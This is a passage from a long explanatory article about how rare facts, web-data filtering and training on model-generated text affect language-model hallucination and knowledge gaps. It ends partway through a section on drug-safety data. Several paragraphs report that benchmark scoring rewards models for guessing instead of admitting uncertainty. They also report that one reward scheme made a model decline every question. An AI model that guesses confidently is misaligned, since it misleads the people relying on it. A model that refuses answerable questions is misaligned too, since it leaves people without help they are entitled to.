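The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 reports, since each reaction contributes its probability multiplied by the chance that it appears in none of those reports. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, gives the same identity. Strictly, an estimate from ten reports is an estimate of the missing mass after nine, but the difference hardly matters in a large sample.

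The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, based on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre (*Besting Good–Turing*, 2025). It works for any distribution, provided the draws are independent and the source doesn't change. Ten reports are far too few for a precise estimate, because the error shrinks only at a rate of roughly 1/√*n*. The estimate also doesn't show which reactions are missing or how dangerous they are.

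### From missing facts to false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses this estimate to derive a minimum rate of false statements for a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and not to act as an assistant. The theorem applies most strongly to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated here if the statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with that same probability in the source of its training text.

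Suppose 20% of the statements in fresh text from that source are absent from the training data. A calibrated model must then generate unseen statements at least about 20% of the time. If it has no means of telling which unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, nearly all of that 20% will be false. The exact bound is

false-statement rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3*e*⁻ˢ/*δ* − √(6 ln(6/*δ*)/*N*)

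*N* is the number of training documents and *δ* is the probability that the bound fails. The table gives an example with *N* = 1,000,000, *δ* = 0.05 and a million false statements for every true one.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monofact rate | Facts that occur exactly once, divided by *N* | 0.20 |
| Miscalibration | Distance of the model's probabilities from calibrated ones, between 0 and 1 | 0 |
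| 3*e*⁻ˢ/*δ* | Allowance for unseen statements that happen to be true, where false statements outnumber true ones by at least *e*ˢ to 1 | 0.00006 |
| √(6 ln(6/*δ*)/*N*) | Allowance for sampling error | 0.0054 |
| False-statement rate | Probability that a generated statement is false | At least 0.195 |

The sampling term is √(6 × ln(6/0.05)/1,000,000) ≈ 0.0054, so with a million documents, sampling error weakens the bound by only about half a percentage point.

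Monofacts matter because their number indicates how many similar facts the training text lacks. The model need not get the monofacts themselves wrong, since each appeared once in its training text and the model may repeat it correctly.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The documents are independent draws from an unchanging source. Each contains at most one fact of the relevant kind, and none contains a falsehood.
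- False statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability.
- The model generates text without a prompt.

Kalai and Vempala showed that false statements would arise even under ideal conditions, without the errors and duplicates of real web text or changes in the world. More text of the same kind may not help much, because in many long-tailed collections a roughly constant fraction of items appears only once, however large the collection grows.

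### Arbitrary facts and facts that follow a rule

The theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally plausible, so it applies only to arbitrary facts, which a reader couldn't work out from the rest of the text. Suppose a single case report describes a seizure in a patient taking two drugs, with no known mechanism. A model that never saw the report can't infer the interaction. Other interactions follow a general rule, such as that a drug builds up in the body when another drug blocks the enzyme that clears it. A model that has learned this rule can apply it to a pair of drugs it has never read about. There is no statistical reason for a model to get such systematic facts wrong, though it may still do so.

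The theorem also doesn't explain some notorious hallucinations. A court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting research that cited invented cases. Kalai and Vempala point out that published works usually appear in many indexes, CVs and reference lists, so few article titles should appear only once in the training text. Invented references probably have other causes, such as a model too small to store all of its training text.

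Gaps in training data may also lead models to invent software packages, since popular package names recur throughout public code and less popular ones appear rarely. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they named did not exist. The best model in a comparable 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%. An attacker can publish malicious software under an invented name, so these errors matter for security whether or not a data gap causes them.

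### Why a model answers instead of abstaining

The 2024 theorem leaves out prompts and the answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both by comparing text generation with a simpler task, Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier decides whether a statement is valid. Half of the test cases are valid statements from the training source, and half are picked at random from all plausible errors.

Any base model can serve as the classifier. If there are *E* possible errors, it accepts a statement when the model gives that statement a probability above 1/*E*, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues proved that

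generation error rate ≥ 2 × (Is-It-Valid error rate) − *V*/*E* − calibration gap

where *V* is the number of valid statements. The calibration gap compares two shares: how much of the model's output lies above the threshold, and how much of the training source does.

The proof has two cases, one for each kind of mistake the classifier can make. If the classifier accepts an error, the model has given that error a probability above 1/*E* and will sometimes generate it. If the classifier rejects a valid statement, the model has given that statement too little probability. Probabilities add up to one, so in a calibrated model the missing probability must be on other statements below the threshold, almost all of which are errors. The factor of two appears because each half of the test set counts for only half of the classifier's score.

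For a birthday absent from the training text, only one of 365 possible dates is right. A classifier judging whether a given date is right can do little better than chance, so its error rate is near one half and the model's is near one. Ordinary training also keeps the calibration gap small, because if statements above the threshold were too common or too rare in the model's output, rescaling their probabilities would lower the training loss.

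Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to prompts by counting the questions that appear exactly once in the training data with a real answer rather than "I don't know". The bound again subtracts a sampling term, now (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, and holds with 99% probability. This term is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.015 for a hundred million, much larger than the earlier one. If a fifth of a hundred million birthday examples are singletons, a perfectly calibrated base model will get at least about 18% of such questions wrong. The paper also constructs a calibrated model whose error rate barely exceeds the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible.

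Later training could teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this, since nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so developers who select models by score will favour those that guess.

They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right gains by answering only if

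*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and a model that is 60% likely to be right would lose three points on average by answering.

This argument about incentives does not come from an experiment on grading, but researchers have tested a similar idea in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded small models for saying "I don't know" to multiple-choice medical questions. Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, while it declined 41% of the questions. The same reward made Granite-3.3-2B decline every question. The method failed on open-ended questions because the starting model said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

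*KARL* (2026) describes how a fixed reward can push a model into abstaining too much. If all the answers it samples for a question are abstentions, they earn the same reward, so the model has no difference to learn from and can get stuck abstaining.

### How much abstention, retrieval and reasoning help

The theorems do not imply that a finished product must hallucinate. A program that looks up answers in a correct database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes a false statement, though it is badly calibrated as a model of text. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also rejects the view that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain.

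Models with similar knowledge can hallucinate at very different rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which builds questions from a database of linked facts, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained more often. But a doctor who gets no answer about a rare reaction still has to find one elsewhere, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both declined about half of the questions.

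Refusals can reverse a model's ranking. In the software-package test, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned but the lowest share of responses containing an invented name (2.15%), largely because it refused 31.5% of the prompts.

A little training data on a subject may be worse than none. *HalluHard* (2026) found that, for questions about art and research, models struggled with obscure real items but more often abstained on completely invented ones. The paper suggests that obscure items appear in the training data just enough to look familiar. If so, rare conditions pose the same danger, because a model recognises the name but lacks the facts.

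Training also affects how often a model declines to answer questions about unfamiliar subjects. *It's All Training* (2026) tested two models on Wikipedia subjects whose articles were left out of the sources for a synthetic training set. When a subject's name still appeared somewhere in that set, the model trained on the set abstained 59% of the time. OLMoE, which was trained on a much broader collection of web text, abstained 2% of the time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because OLMoE's training text probably covered many of the subjects.

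Many errors on rare facts come from failed recall rather than missing data. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) analysed 4 million responses from 13 models to separate facts a model had never stored from facts it had stored but failed to recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in the test. Recall failed disproportionately on rare facts, and letting a model reason before answering recovered a substantial fraction of them. This suggests improving recall rather than adding data, but better recall can't help with facts that never reached the training text, such as a drug reaction that nobody reported.

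Smaller models can rank the correct answer to a question about a rare fact far below other options. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) took questions that models had answered wrongly with high confidence and measured where the models ranked the first word-piece of the correct answer among all possible next ones. For Mistral-7B, the median rank was 6 for common facts and 42 for rare ones. For more than a third of the questions about rare facts, the word-piece was not in the top 100, so sampling a few extra answers would seldom produce the correct one.

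Other evidence suggests, though only weakly, that rarity matters little. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) asked models to match medical terms to codes in SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary. The researchers used 100,000 hospital discharge summaries to estimate how common each concept was. The models invented more codes for rarer concepts, but the correlation was only −0.039, which explains about 0.15% of the variation. The evidence is weak because discharge summaries may be a poor guide to the models' training text, and because a straight-line correlation can miss a pattern when a few concepts are thousands of times more common than the rest.

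Looking facts up makes a model less dependent on memory, but search systems can also miss rare subjects. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that dense retrievers, which use a neural network to match questions with documents, work best on subjects that were common in their training data. On simple questions about named things, they did much worse than an older keyword method. The paper concludes that retrieval alone does not close the gap for rare subjects. Even if the database contains a document about a rare reaction, the retriever might still miss it.

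### New statements, both true and false

If calibration forces a base model to make false statements, giving up calibration might look like a cure. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within Kalai and Vempala's framework this helps only if the model also stops producing new statements. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that its output is absent from the training data. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

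false-statement rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K*/(*δU*))

where *K* is the maximum number of true statements and *U* is the number of unseen ones. If *K*/*U* is one in a million and *δ* is 0.05, at least 99.998% of the model's new output is false. The result doesn't require calibration, and it drops Kalai and Vempala's assumption that unseen statements have equal expected probability. It still requires them to be equally likely to be true.

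Das and Srivastava tested the idea on simple models that predict each word from the one to six words before it. They trained these on 2,350 short customer reviews, then asked people and four language models whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs judged not to be reviews closely followed the share that were new. But such models often produce nonsense, so the experiment is weak evidence about a modern model that states a wrong drug dose in fluent English.

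The framework also counts a statement as true only if the source of the training text could have produced it, and the equal-plausibility assumption rules out learning which new statements are promising. Almost no discovery is possible under those conditions. Yet AI systems proved new theorems in 2026, so they must be able to separate some new truths from falsehoods.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace the assumption with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. Chemistry, for example, makes some untested compounds far more likely than others. If a fraction *γ* of a model's frontier output is true, then

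correct discoveries / false frontier statements = *γ*/(1 − *γ*)

With *γ* = 1/2, a model makes one discovery for each false statement, and with *γ* = 1/10 it makes one for every nine false statements. Discoveries and false statements both come from the probability that the model assigns to unseen statements, which in a calibrated model tends to grow with the monofact rate. Rare items in the data should therefore increase both discoveries and errors.

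To test this, the group trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on materials science and on genomics. In each field they built training sets of equal size with monofact rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Their definition of a monofact was looser than Kalai and Vempala's:

- **Materials:** a monofact was a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that appeared in only one training example. The model had to give the exact formula of a material from a description of its properties and structure. All the test formulas came from a later version of the database.
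- **Genomics:** a monofact was a DNA sequence that shared no more than 150 bases with any other in the training set. The model had to find the exact edit to a 200-base sequence that would change gene activity in a specified way.

In the materials test, gpt-oss-20b produced the right formula within 16 attempts for 21.3% of cases at a monofact rate of 0, 22.5% at 0.5 and 27.8% at 1. Most of the 6.5-point gain came as the rate rose from 0.5 to 1. Correct answers also rose steadily in genomics, and with both models.

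Datasets with more monofacts are usually more varied, which could explain the gain. To test this, the group built more materials datasets, each with 10,000 examples covering the same 5,000 combinations of elements, and varied only how many of those combinations appeared once. Discovery still rose as more combinations appeared only once. The benefit disappeared when the group trained models for three or five passes over the same data, which made them less well calibrated at high monofact rates. Monofacts from genomics alone did not improve materials discovery, so rare data from one field can't simply replace rare data from another.

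These experiments are good evidence that the composition of the training set affects discovery, at least on these tasks. But they measure whether a model rediscovers recorded answers, so if it proposed a different but usable material, that answer would count as a hallucination.

### What deleting rare items could do

Developers might delete rare items to remove what looks like noise or to reduce hallucinations. Suppose a model gives 30% of its probability to unseen statements, four-fifths of that falls on the frontier, and a quarter of its frontier statements are true. It then makes new correct statements 6% of the time and false ones 24% of the time. If deleting rare items cut the unseen share to 10% and changed nothing else, those figures would fall to 2% and 8%. Making fewer unseen statements would reduce both the model's errors and its new correct statements by two-thirds.

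This remains a prediction because Uzunoglu and colleagues changed the mix of their training sets while keeping the size fixed, rather than deleting rare items from an existing set. However, discovery and hallucination both rose with the monofact rate on held-out materials from the same version of the database as the training data.

Deleting facts that appear only once also lowers the measured monofact rate, but it doesn't fill the gaps in the model's knowledge. Removing C, D and E from the hospital's ten reports lowers the rate from 3/10 to 0, but patients still suffer those reactions. A calibrated model trained on the remaining seven reports would mention only A and B unprompted, and what it said would be true. But if a doctor asked about C, the model would have to abstain or guess.

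Deleting rare examples could even increase errors on new kinds of cases, and it probably would have done so in the test on later materials. In that test, 72.3% of the cases involved combinations of elements absent from training, and nearly all of the models' answers were new at every monofact rate. As the monofact rate rose, the models gave more correct answers and fewer false ones.

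## What authors leave out and filters remove from web text

Most rare material disappears long before a training set is finished. Writers leave out many events, developers' filters discard most of what they do publish, and some of the remaining text comes from other models, which may leave out still more.

Suppose a forklift reverses towards a warehouse worker, who jumps clear. After several such near misses, the drivers quietly avoid the official route, which has a blind corner. A language model can learn about the near miss or the workaround from web text only if someone describes it online and filters don't remove the page.

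### Why text frequencies differ from real ones

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) use the term reporting bias for the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. Researchers can measure this form of author bias when they have a separate count of the events. For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme compared US transport statistics for 2006 with phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text. The last column below shows mentions per crash.

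| Vehicle | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The text covers crashes from many years and countries, so the last column is useful only for comparing rows. A plane crash gets roughly 2,700 times as many mentions as a motorcycle crash. Someone who judged risk by counting phrases would conclude that planes crash more than twice as often as motorcycles.

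People underreport ordinary events in writing. In the same text, "was late" appears about 15 times as often as "was on time", and "murdered" appears more often than "breathed". Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly by a rule of conversation that people leave out what they expect others to know already. They also suggest that people seldom mention unusual events that seem trivial.

Both habits would hide the warehouse's problem, because the drivers all know about the workaround and the near miss caused no injury or damage. Gordon and Van Durme did not count near misses or workarounds, so this is an inference from their account. Testing it would require an independent record of such events, like the transport statistics for crashes.

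A little arithmetic shows how large the distortion could be. If events of type *i* happen *fᵢ* times and each produces *rᵢ* mentions on average, then

share of mentions about type *i* = *fᵢrᵢ* / Σ *fⱼrⱼ*

Suppose an industry has 600 near misses for every serious injury. If one near miss in a thousand is mentioned once and each injury is mentioned 50 times, the text will contain 0.6 mentions of near misses for every 50 of injuries. A model that reproduced these frequencies exactly would mention injuries about 83 times as often as near misses. Collecting more text of the same kind would not change that ratio.

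Writers sometimes hint at knowledge they don't state. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, a complaint that a new driver "took the official route and nearly hit someone" would imply that experienced drivers avoid that route. A system that learns from such hints can learn more than a count of explicit statements would suggest.

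Larger language models seem to pick up some of what writers leave out. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects. Writers tend to mention an object's colour when it is unusual. Earlier studies had found that small models such as GPT-2 amplified this bias, but the 2022 paper found that very large ones such as PaLM and GPT-3 overcame some of it. Colour is an easy case, though, because many texts mention the colour of common objects in passing. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that heavy coverage of unlikely events may also make it harder for models to tell them from likely ones.

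An error blamed on reporting bias may have another cause. In *The Limitations of Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Generative AI*, Marwala describes asking ChatGPT about Tshianeo Marwala, the author's grandmother. ChatGPT answered that she was the author's wife. Marwala attributes this to training text that links public figures with their spouses more often than with their grandparents. That is plausible, but the model may instead have had no information about her and guessed, and one answer isn't enough to tell which happened.

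These studies show that text does not accurately reflect how common events are, and that some models reproduce this bias. They did not test whether the bias leaves a model without knowledge of near misses or unsafe workarounds.

### How a web page becomes training data

Even if the warehouse worker does post about the forklift, the post may never reach a model. Many language models learn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but developers usually discard most of it first. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured how much of a sample several common filters keep, counting in tokens, the words and word-pieces that a model processes.

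| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two uses of common words such as "the", "of" and "with" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of the above and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages left after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

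The first three rows each apply one filter alone, while the last two apply a whole series.

Simple filtering rules can discard useful safety records. The log entry "Pump 3 tripped 02:10, alarm silenced, restarted manually" contains none of the eight words on the stop-word list, so a page with only that entry would fail that test. The filters for C4, a widely used training set made from 2019 web pages, also discarded lines without closing punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. Those rules remove menus and other clutter, but they also remove many tables and terse logs.

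C4's builders kept a page only if language-detection software gave it at least a 99% probability of being English. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such software is unreliable for minority dialects and for languages with little written text, so filters drop text written in them. A model could therefore miss an accident report because a witness wrote it in one of those dialects or languages.

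Deduplication software looks for pages that are identical or share long runs of words, and keeps one copy. If 500 websites repost the same recall notice, deduplication may leave one copy, and a fact that appeared 500 times becomes a monofact. But deduplication also removes millions of copies of privacy policies and advertisements, so every remaining page makes up a larger share of the data. A warning's share rises or falls depending on how often people copied it compared with everything else.

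Which pages a filter removes matters as well as how many. Even a severe filter would seldom erase a well-documented hazard if it removed pages at random. DCLM-Baseline keeps 2.1% of the original tokens, or about 7% of the English text. If 100 English pages of average length describe a hazard and each has a 7% chance of surviving, about seven will remain, and the chance of losing them all is well below 1%. But if their style or vocabulary cuts each page's chance to a tenth of that, there is a nearly even chance that none will remain for the model to train on.

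### Words that remove a whole page

A blocklist is a list of words or websites that trigger removal. C4's builders discarded every page containing any word on a list originally compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. If a colleague replies to the forklift post with one listed obscenity, the filter removes the whole page.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what this rule removed. The rule cut the number of pages by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but the number of tokens by about 21%. The discarded pages were much longer on average, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

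The group sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 clusters by their vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, contained largely sexual content. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The rule also removed 42% of the pages that a dialect model classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those it classified as White-aligned. The dialect model was trained on tweets and census data, so these labels describe the language of a page rather than its author.

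Blocking websites by list can cause similar mistakes. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, intended to remove fraudulent and adult sites. The paper reports that commonly used lists also included popular blogging platforms, where someone might well describe a near miss.

Developers now have many alternatives to C4's list. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports and papers and found eight strategies for removing harmful text. Newer methods have not solved the problem, however. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited two word lists and two classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned people's gender or origin. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept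 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged.

That figure probably overstates the error rate on ordinary web text, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students also disagreed with each other in 15% of cases. The audit also found that the filters let harmful text through. Of the sentences that passed all four filters, a separate safety model labelled 2,948 toxic or demeaning. Loosening the filters would recover some useful text but still let these sentences through, and tightening them would discard more useful text.

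### What a quality score measures

Quality classifiers work by comparison with text that developers already trust. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual method:

1. Choose a reference set of good text, such as Wikipedia articles or well-written answers to questions.
2. Convert the reference pages and a sample of ordinary web pages into lists of numbers that represent their content.
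3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Score every web page and keep the highest-scoring fraction.

If the classifier is as accurate as possible and saw equal numbers of both groups, its score for page *x* is

score(*x*) = *p*(*x* | reference) / [*p*(*x* | reference) + *p*(*x* | web)]

A page scores 0.8 if it is four times as likely to come from the reference set as from the web, and 0.1 if it is nine times as likely to come from the web. The formula doesn't account for accuracy, so a correct account of a forklift hazard will score badly if it reads like an ordinary forum post.

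Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter, whose reference texts included Wikipedia, books and popular news articles. They ran it on 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. Schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores. The separate effects were modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a score one percentage point higher, and all the measured factors together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

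Subject and style affected the filter's scores more. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, which would lower the scores of people's accounts of their own near misses. The filter also gave similar scores to news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable and unreliable. GPT-3's developers let some low-scoring pages into its training data at random.

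A more recent kind of classifier is trained to predict a language model's ratings of how educational each page is. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether style alone could change the result by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu, a widely used classifier of this type, rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5. About 6% or 7% of the pages had been rejected before the rewrite and were accepted after it. The rewriting model may have changed some of the substance, but scores rose in all 26 subject areas they checked.

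These tests provide good evidence that quality filters select for style and subject as well as substance. None of them checked whether a model gave a wrong answer because a filter had removed a page containing a safety fact.

### Why developers filter anyway

Developers with only enough computing power to train on part of the web's text usually get a better model by filtering out spam, broken formatting and repetition. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered text did better on eight standard tasks than models trained on a random selection. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering generally raised small models' scores on school science questions.

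Their results also show that a benchmark can miss harm done by filtering. With two of the reference sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference text itself worse than models trained on unfiltered data. When they split one reference set into ten parts by score, stricter filtering improved predictions on the highest-scoring part and sharply worsened them on the lowest-scoring part. They argue that the low-scoring text is probably noisier, so removing it helps on most tasks. But filtering would also remove anything useful in that text, and the science questions would not reveal the loss.

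The advantage of filtering also shrinks as computing power grows. Mohri and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, both unfiltered and filtered. Small models did better with filtered data. A model with a billion parameters did better with unfiltered text than with RefinedWeb, one of the filtered versions, after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion.

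This happened even though the tests measured how well the models predicted clean and educational text, which should favour filtering. Adding ordinary pages with their words in random order even helped the larger models, perhaps because related words still appeared together. Mohri and colleagues think a large enough model can learn from bad text without this interfering with what it learns from good text.

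They also checked whether filters are needed to keep out falsehoods. Questions on medical genetics had an average of 2.80 matching web pages that supported the right answer and 0.23 that contradicted it. An AI model judged the pages, and the check covered only a few subjects, but the results suggest that direct contradictions are much rarer than irrelevant text.

Developers are unlikely to stop filtering soon. Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl archive would beat training on the filtered RefinedWeb dataset only at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. This projection extrapolates far beyond their experiments, the largest of which used 10 billion tokens.

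### When missing text becomes missing knowledge

The clearest evidence that filtering removes knowledge comes from developers who filtered data for that purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a language model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the same number of tokens, with and without text on the subject.

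The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology, and the group saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. These results give people worried about misuse a strong argument for filters.

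A careless filter could also remove knowledge that people need. O'Brien and colleagues used a word list to find suspicious documents, and in one version a trained classifier then checked the results. In the data for the last stage of training, the word list flagged 9.36% of documents, but the classifier rejected only 4.96% of the total, clearing nearly half of what the word list alone would have removed.

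In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested filtering by removing medical text from training data. Their largest models then learned medicine as slowly as if they had 7,000 times less computing power. The effect grew with model size, and the method could still work when some labels for what to remove were wrong. Removing individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. A developer could use this method to remove dangerous details while keeping the warnings around them.

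These experiments show that filtering can remove medical and biological knowledge, which often matters for safety. But the researchers were trying to remove as much as possible on one subject, while an ordinary quality filter usually removes only some of the pages on a subject. We can only infer how much less a model would learn about forklift accidents if a filter removed 90% of the pages on them.

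An experiment on offensive text comes closer to showing an accidental loss. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, adding text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, in shares from 0 to 25%. As the share from 4chan rose, the models became steadily better at recognising toxic text but also produced more of it.

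The group then steered the models away from toxic output by adjusting their internal signals while they generated text. With this steering, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan data produced less toxic text than models trained on none, but too much reversed the benefit. Filtering out every abusive page can therefore make a model less able to recognise abuse and harder to correct. The experiment used small models and one unusually toxic source, so the best proportion of toxic data for a larger model may be quite different.

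### Training on text that models wrote

Some pages that pass every filter have no human author. Dodge and colleagues found that Google's patent site supplied more of C4's text than any other website, and that up to about a tenth of the patents in C4, possibly slightly more, were machine translations from other languages. C4's text was collected in 2019, before chatbots made it easy to produce fluent text on any subject. Models trained on machine-generated text also miss whatever the earlier models left out.

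Rare subjects are the most likely to be lost, because even a fair sample can miss them. If 1% of workplace reports concern forklifts, a random sample of 100 reports has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none about forklifts. If the next model is trained only on that sample, and can write only about subjects in its training data, forklifts cannot reappear in its output.

Now suppose each model writes 100 reports that become the only training data for the next. Even if every model copies the proportions in its data exactly, chance alone will keep removing rare subjects:

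| Samples drawn so far | Chance that forklifts have disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | about 73% |
| 10 | about 84% |

Random sampling favours no subject, so the share of forklift reports stays at 1% on average. Many samples contain no forklift reports, but others contain two or more, which offsets the loss. However, a subject that reaches zero never returns, and eventually one subject fills the whole sample. The chance that this subject is forklifts equals their original share of 1%, so forklift reports eventually disappear with 99% probability. Larger samples delay the loss, but much rarer subjects remain at risk.

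Real language models differ from this example in two ways. They can combine familiar ideas into something absent from their data, which may bring a lost subject back. They also often discard unlikely words when generating text, which would make rare subjects disappear faster.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the cycle. Later models got worse at predicting the original text. By the ninth generation, a model prompted with a passage about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The researchers call this decline model collapse. Models first lose the rare cases in the tail of the distribution, and later their output barely resembles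 the original data.

Most of that damage depended on discarding the original text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of it in each round, performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept all the original data and added each new batch of generated data to it. They tested language models trained on short children's stories, as well as models of images and molecules. The models got steadily worse when each new batch replaced the earlier data, but accumulating the data prevented the collapse.

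They also proved the difference for linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight-line relationship. If each model learns only from the previous one's output, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, the multiple is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

which never exceeds about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original in the first case and about 1.55 times in the second. Accumulation works because each new batch makes up a smaller part of the growing pool, so its errors have less influence.

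Keeping the original data also means that a recorded forklift report never disappears from the pool, though it can still become harder to learn from. If one report in 100 concerns forklifts, adding nine generated batches of the same size with no forklift reports lowers the share to one in 1,000. Such a change would barely affect the average scores in these experiments.

A stable error is also a weak result, since a developer would expect more human-written text to improve the model. Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) analysed regression models in *Strong Model Collapse* whose training data always contained a fixed share of generated examples, and found that even a small share could stop the models from improving as the dataset grew. This does not contradict the work on accumulation, which was about whether errors grow without limit.

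Mohri and colleagues expect the share of AI-written text in Common Crawl to rise, and say it is unclear whether this will harm full-sized language models trained on the web. They found that large models tolerate added junk such as random strings and shuffled words. This is only mildly reassuring, because a fluent report that omits the forklift is harder to tell apart from good writing than such junk is.

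Experiments on model collapse show that rare content can disappear in a closed loop, where models train on the output of earlier models. They do not measure how much safety knowledge is lost from a working product, whose developers can add human-written text and check what models produce. Older archives are one source of such text, but the one that Mohri and colleagues used stops before 2023, so it can't contain reports of faults in a forklift that went on sale in 2025.

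## Drug-safety models that never saw the rejected compounds

Drug companies discard compounds that their chemists expect to do harm. This is selection on outcome, a sampling bias in which cases are missing because someone expected, or saw, a bad result. Web filters, by contrast, discard pages for their style or vocabulary, regardless of their content.

Chemists reject some molecules because they contain a structural alert, a group of atoms associated with toxicity. They reject others for doing badly in an early test or looking wrong to an experienced chemist. Rejected compounds rarely go through the later studies that would show whether they were toxic, so a safety model, which predicts toxicity from a molecule's structure, learns mostly from the compounds that chemists kept. Generative design models can propose close relatives of the rejected molecules, and developers who score these with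 the safety model are relying mostly on data from the kept compounds.

### How a 60% risk can look like 20%

Here is an invented example. Chemists consider 100 compounds that share a suspect structure, and screening discards 95 of them.

| Compounds | Toxic | Safe | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Discarded | 59 | 36 | 62% |
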